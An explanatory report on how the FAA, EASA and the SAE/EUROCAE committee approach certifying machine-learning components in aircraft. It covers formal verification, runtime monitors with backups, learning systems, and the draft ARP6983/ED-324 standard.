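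The method worked because a few numbers describe the encounter and the engineers could write the desired behaviour in terms of them. Nobody can write an inequality that defines a runway in pixels. Large networks are also hard to analyse. In the common type of network whose neurons either pass a value on or output zero, 50 neurons have up to 2⁵⁰ (about a million billion) combinations of these two states. Analysis programs can rule out most combinations without checking each one, but even a small image-processing network has hundreds of thousands of neurons, according to *AI Verification Tools* (Agogino, 2025). Agogino, whose group at NASA's Ames Research Center builds verification tools, told an FAA meeting that many systems are too complex to verify formally.

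The group has several methods that stop short of a full proof. One is to set a requirement for the whole aircraft instead of the network, such as staying within a set number of metres of the centre line, and to analyse the worst case. NASA (2024) describes a second method, which uses a tool called Prophecy to extract rules of the form "whenever these neurons show this pattern, the output has this property". Engineers can analyse these rules, but inputs that match no rule remain unexplained. A third method uses AdaStress, a tool that learns where a system is most likely to fail and concentrates tests there. Agogino reports that AdaStress found previously unknown failure conditions in a case study, although a search that finds no failures does not prove that none exist.

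Because of these limits, Cofer would allow networks up to level A only if they are simple, with a small number of well-defined sensor readings and no images. He would also require formal methods, other mathematical reasoning or extremely dense testing to show that they have no unintended behaviour. Formal analysis is therefore least useful for camera-based functions, which are the main use the industry wants to make of networks.

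### Handing control to a backup

Runtime assurance is meant to limit the consequences if the network malfunctions. A monitor checks the network's output during flight and switches to a backup if the output looks unsafe. In a collision avoidance demonstration that Cofer describes, a neural network and a conventional backup planner each proposed a route around the other aircraft. Separate software predicted where both aircraft would go under each plan and chose one of the plans. The engineers also tested a deliberately defective network.

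Holloway's definition of innocuity allows unwanted behaviour as long as its impact is acceptable, and an "implementation" can be several connected items. An applicant could therefore argue that the network, monitor and backup together satisfy innocuity even if the network alone does not.

The FAA wants research to answer three questions before relying on this argument: whether the designers built the monitor's evaluation model correctly, how confident anyone can be in the backup's guarantee, and why a backup that can guarantee safe performance is not used as the primary system.

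To answer the last question, applicants must say what the network contributes, and in some cases they have a good answer. The network is justified when a simple backup is safe but cannot do the job. For example, climbing away from the runway is usually safe, but an aircraft that always does this never lands. If the backup can do the job nearly as well as the network, the applicant has added a component that is hard to certify for a small gain.

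It also points out that the guarantee usually holds only if the backup takes over in time. Suppose an aircraft is drifting towards the runway's edge at two metres a second, and the backup needs six metres to stop the drift. The monitor must switch to the backup while at least six metres remain, plus two metres for every second it takes to detect the problem. If the margin is too small, the backup cannot keep the aircraft on the runway, and if it is too large, the backup will keep taking over from the network during harmless drifts.

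A monitor is harder to build when the network it checks is used for perception. To detect that the network has put the runway in the wrong place, the monitor needs another source of position, such as satellite navigation, and if that source is accurate and dependable enough, the designers may not need the camera. The monitor and backup must also meet high assurance levels, because safety now depends on them. Conventional software can do that under DO-178C, so runtime assurance probably offers the best chance of using a complex network in a critical function, provided the backup can act safely without the same camera.

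### Systems that keep learning

All of this concerns learned AI. A learning AI system, by contrast, keeps changing in service, so an applicant cannot have each version approved before it flies. The FAA concludes that assurance would have to address the learning itself, and suggests that new rules might require active monitoring or repeated certification.

Pham compares the problem with adaptive control. A fixed controller may work only within a range of conditions, so engineers sometimes design a controller that adjusts its own settings as conditions change. He told Adams that some adaptive controllers "fluctuate so badly" that they are unusable, so regulators look at the rule that governs the adjustment.

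In a simple invented example, a controller has one setting, whose correct value is 1, and at each step it adds *k* times the remaining error to that setting. Starting from 0 with *k* = 0.5, the setting goes to 0.5, 0.75 and 0.875, and approaches 1. With *k* = 2.5 it goes to 2.5, −1.25 and 4.375, and the swings keep growing. Each step multiplies the error by 1 − *k*, so an engineer can prove that the setting will converge whenever *k* is between 0 and 2. With that proof, the regulator can approve the rule without inspecting every value the setting will take.

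The comparison gives the FAA a place to start, but a learning network is much harder to certify. It may have a million settings instead of one, and nobody knows their correct values. Even a learning rule that always settles could produce the wrong behaviour if the aircraft meets unrepresentative conditions, such as a month of flights from a single airport. More data also arrive after the aircraft enters service, so no one could check in advance that the data are complete, even if a method existed.

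Pham said in 2024 that the FAA was studying learning AI "with no clear conclusion yet", and he called learned AI "a lot easier to address". In the roadmap, learning AI has a lower priority and is expected to remain at the earliest stage of research for more than three years.

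## The SAE and EUROCAE standard, and the FAA's reservations

The FAA expects an industry standard to fill part of the gap in its guidance on learned AI. SAE, an engineering standards body based in the United States, and EUROCAE, which writes standards for aviation equipment in Europe, set up a joint committee in 2019 to write it. SAE calls the committee G-34 and the draft standard ARP6983, while EUROCAE calls them WG-114 and ED-324.

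### How far the FAA relies on the standard

The FAA's commitment to the standard is fairly loose. In its roadmap, the FAA says it supports developing new AI standards in G-34, but it names only the committee, not the document. It promises to use industry standards once they are complete and where they are appropriate. Its milestones include the committee's standard for learned AI, with the date still to be determined.

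The separate standard on black-box validation also has no set date. It was only a proposal in 2024, and the FAA left the standards bodies to decide which of them would write it.

The FAA says the timing of its own guidance will depend on "the pace of experience and consensus standards" and on changes in the technology. A late SAE and EUROCAE standard could therefore delay that guidance, but the FAA can still learn from individual projects in the meantime. The agency also writes that a single guideline defining one type of evidence for all AI applications "might not be feasible, usable, or appropriate".

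### What the draft covers

The committee presented its seventh draft at an FAA technical exchange meeting in August 2025, at Pham's invitation. The slides, SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), describe a method built around the "machine learning constituent", one or more models and the data processing they need to run, which developers treat as a single unit for assurance. In a runway detector, it might include the code that resizes the camera image, the network, and the code that converts the network's output into metres. Grouping these parts is useful because a network can fail even when its weights are right, for example if the aircraft's software crops images differently from the training software.

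Engineers often draw development as a V, with requirements becoming more detailed down the left side and tests working back up the right. The draft joins two Vs into a W. As Bezzecchi and colleagues explain, developers use the first V to write the constituent's requirements, prepare the data, and train and check the model. In the second, they build the trained model into the aircraft's software or hardware. DO-178C still applies to the software, and a companion standard, DO-254, to the hardware. The draft therefore follows Pham's advice to keep existing methods where they work. It adds new steps between the component's requirement and the trained model, where conventional methods fail.

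Between the two Vs, developers must show that the model will perform as well in the aircraft as it did in training. The two versions can differ because aircraft computers often store numbers less precisely. Suppose a neuron takes a weighted sum of 1,000 inputs, each equal to 1, and the aircraft's computer rounds every weight to two decimal places. Each weight can be wrong by up to 0.005. If the rounding errors are random, they will mostly cancel and typically shift the total by about 0.09, but if they all go the same way, they could shift it by up to 5. Bezzecchi and colleagues note that developers have to assess the match between the two versions after integration, because they cannot check it by looking at each software or hardware item separately.

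The draft's main aim is learning assurance, a concept it shares with EASA. Under EASA's definition, learning assurance covers results as well as procedures. Errors in the learning process must be corrected, and the constituent must meet its requirements "at a specified level of performance", generalise to new inputs and be robust.

Data management is part of the same process. Developers set quality criteria for the data, document how they collected and prepared them, and divide them into three sets. They use the training set to adjust the model's weights, the validation set to compare models during development, and the test set to judge the final model. Showing that the data are complete remains difficult under the draft.

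The first issue covers only supervised learning that finishes before the model enters service, and only functions that the safety assessment rates DAL C or lower. The committee has also left out information security and human factors, though it has set up subgroups on both. It plans to cover more techniques in a second issue, including reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards.

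The standard goes up to DAL C, one level above the Collins altitude adviser. The missing link in traceability begins to matter at that level. Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the committee, which includes regulators, has not agreed on guidance for levels A and B.

### A late standard

The committee first set out why the existing standards were inadequate, and EUROCAE's terms for the group allowed six months for this. The resulting 61-page report, SAE International's *AIR6988 Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021), appeared in April 2021, more than a year after the committee started work. The committee's next publication, SAE International's *AIR6987 Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2024), appeared in December 2024. It is a 25-page taxonomy that defines terms but gives no guidance or objectives.

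SAE's first ballot on the standard itself closed on 7 April 2025 and produced about 1,800 comments. Ballot comments can concern anything from spelling to the whole method, so the total doesn't measure how much the members disagreed. EUROCAE opened a 45-day consultation on 1 August. The committee then planned a second SAE ballot for March 2026 and publication in June 2026.

ED-324 missed the June date. On 27 October 2026, EUROCAE's web page *WG-114 Artificial Intelligence* still listed it as a draft, with a new target of 31 December 2026. The committee had planned a companion document on use cases for the second quarter of 2026, but its target had moved to June 2027. That delay matters to applicants because the use cases are meant to show how to apply the standard to real functions.

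So neither regulator had a final text to accept in late October. Developers have been expecting EASA to accept one. *Open-source Stand-Alone Versatile Tensor Accelerator* (2025), a paper on a processor for running neural networks, says the standard is expected to become a means of compliance with the coming European rules. According to Bezzecchi and colleagues, EASA's conditions are that the standard continue to apply to air traffic management as well as aircraft, cover the whole path from model to constituent, and reflect practice across a wide range of industry projects. EASA was also worried that the standard would not be ready in time for its own rulemaking.

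### Process and performance

Bezzecchi and colleagues report that the FAA is concerned about the draft standard's emphasis on development processes "rather than on the evaluation of the deployed artifact ...". This is an industry account, and the FAA did not make the criticism in its roadmap. But the concern is consistent with Pham's view that verification should not depend on how the developer built the item, and with the FAA's plan to judge deployed systems by the six engineering characteristics.

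The engineer Kim Wasson drew the underlying distinction between process assurance and performance assurance in 2023. Broadly, process assurance is confidence based on how developers worked, while performance assurance is based on how the finished system behaves.

In their slides, SAE International and EUROCAE describe their approach as performance-based, on the grounds that safety in machine learning is "synonymous with performance at thresholds and error acceptance". System-level requirements guide performance and data quality as well as the process. Developers must also verify the trained model against its requirements, so the draft does take the finished product into account. The disagreement with the FAA is about how much of the evidence should come from that product.

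"Synonymous" is too strong, though. In Pai's example of taxiway signs, the accuracy the network needed to meet a single safety target varied widely with how the system combined the images and whether the errors coincided. The committee also states that a deployed model is either correct and qualified or incorrect and not qualified. This makes sense only if "correct" means that the model meets its threshold, since even a useful network will get some images wrong.

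The FAA still needs some process evidence, because some facts about a model can be learned only from records of its development. Suppose a company trains 20 networks, each of which would be right on 98% of images in the long run, and tests them all on the same 1,000 images. If their mistakes are unrelated, the best of the 20 will probably get about 988 right by luck. If the company reported only that result, the network would seem to be 98.8% accurate, and nobody could discover the problem by examining the network itself. The company can avoid this problem by choosing the network using one set of images and testing it on another, but an inspector needs the development records to confirm that it did. Records can also show who labelled the images and which version of the data produced the model in the aircraft.

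But developers can follow and document every step and still produce a network that mistakes a wet road for a runway. Regulators accept process evidence for conventional software partly because they have decades of experience with programs developed that way. The best argument for the FAA's position is that regulators have no comparable experience with learning assurance, so they have much less reason to believe that a stricter learning process leads to a safer network.

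Performance evidence is more direct, but it covers only the conditions in the test and costs more to gather as the consequences of failure grow. At level C, the usual limit for large transport aeroplanes is around one failure in 100,000 flight hours. To show by flight testing alone that a system meets this limit, a company would need about 300,000 hours without a failure, or about eight years with ten aircraft each flying ten hours a day. For a level D function such as the Collins adviser, the FAA can reasonably rely mostly on measured performance. At level C, it will probably need more of the process evidence that the committee wants to standardise, unless simulation can replace most of the flying.

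An applicant could use much of the same work for both the draft standard and the FAA's requirements. Test results gathered under the draft could support the FAA's requirements on precision and expected error, provided the applicant repeated enough of the tests on the deployed version. The applicant might also have to measure sensitivity and confidence. The amount of extra work would depend on the wording of the objectives in the final standard and on how much evidence the FAA asks for, neither of which is settled.

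### EASA's rules and the FAA's projects

Bezzecchi and colleagues call the European approach "standards-first" and the American one "applications-first". EASA began publishing detailed guidance in 2021 in a series of concept papers that set objectives for applicants. For example, applicants must test a model on independent data and give numerical limits on how much worse it could perform on new inputs.

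EASA also classifies AI systems by the role people play. Level 1 systems assist a person, Level 2 systems work with a person who oversees them, and Level 3 systems may operate with little or no human intervention. These levels are separate from DALs. An altitude adviser that a pilot can ignore would be Level 1 and DAL D, but a system that assists the pilot with something more critical could be Level 1 and DAL C.

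EASA has started to turn this guidance into rules. It published its first proposal, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025 in response to the European Union's AI Act, a general law that sets requirements for high-risk AI systems. Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, reports that the proposal sets general standards for AI assurance, human factors and ethics, and applies to systems that assist people or cooperate with them. Public comments closed in March 2026. Bailey (2025), in *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation*, reported that a second proposal would follow in 2026 to apply the general framework to particular areas of aviation. As of September 2026, EASA had not published its responses to the comments or the second proposal.

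EASA was therefore right to worry about timing, since it had to consult on its first rules before the industry standard was ready. In June 2026, it continued to expand its own guidance with a draft of its third concept paper, which adds reinforcement learning, AI that reasons with explicit symbols and rules, and Level 3 systems. The first issue of ARP6983/ED-324 will cover neither of those two kinds of AI because it is limited to supervised learning. In September, EASA (2026) described its approach to regulators from Asia and the Pacific without mentioning the standard.

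Despite their different labels, the two regulators' methods overlap. EASA also handles early projects case by case, using special conditions and its equivalent of issue papers. Bezzecchi and colleagues expected its first formal approvals by the end of 2025. Like the FAA, EASA is starting with less critical functions, and at first it will not accept machine learning at DAL A or B.

Pham and EASA differ more over explainability. Pham mainly wants a functional description of what a component does. EASA wants people to have understandable information, suited to their needs, on how an application "produces its results". An engineer might need to see which parts of an image influenced a runway estimate, while a pilot might need to know when to distrust the estimate. EASA accepts that full insight into a model may be impossible and expects additional safety measures in those cases. A company could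 therefore satisfy Pham with good measurements of a network's behaviour and still have more to do for EASA. EASA's framework also includes ethics, which the FAA left out of its roadmap.

The FAA's approach lets a company start before general rules exist, but an agreement on one project gives the next applicant only limited help. The agency planned to turn its experience into general policy through a series of documents:

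| Document | Purpose | Date planned in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Policy statement | Tell applicants to disclose their use of AI and discuss certification early | Draft in late 2024 |
| Policy memo | List points for the FAA and an applicant to discuss before writing an issue paper | Draft in late 2024 |
| Certification position papers | Set out stable policy on particular uses of machine learning | Early 2026 |
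| Advisory circulars | Give general guidance, harmonised with other regulators | None given |

The position papers are the important step, because each would generalise from several issue papers on the same kind of use. The FAA planned to study three kinds of use for networks: replacing slow calculations, recognising features in an image, and perceiving an aircraft's surroundings. The Collins adviser belongs to the first kind, so it gives the FAA little basis for generalising about the other two, where the right answers are harder to establish and the industry has more to gain.

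In 2025, Bezzecchi and colleagues were still asking the FAA and EASA to publish more detailed papers on common uses, so that applicants would know what to expect. They warn that without a common process, companies would have to certify the same system twice, at a cost that would probably keep machine learning out of aircraft. They want the two regulators to accept each other's findings under an existing safety agreement and to run joint pilot projects. Rulemaking will be harder to align, which Warwick, in *EASA Takes New Path To Certifying Safety-Critical AI For Aviation*, attributes to the very different ways the European Union and the United States make their rules. Until the regulators agree, Bezzecchi and colleagues advise companies to design modular machine learning components that can meet whichever requirement is stricter.
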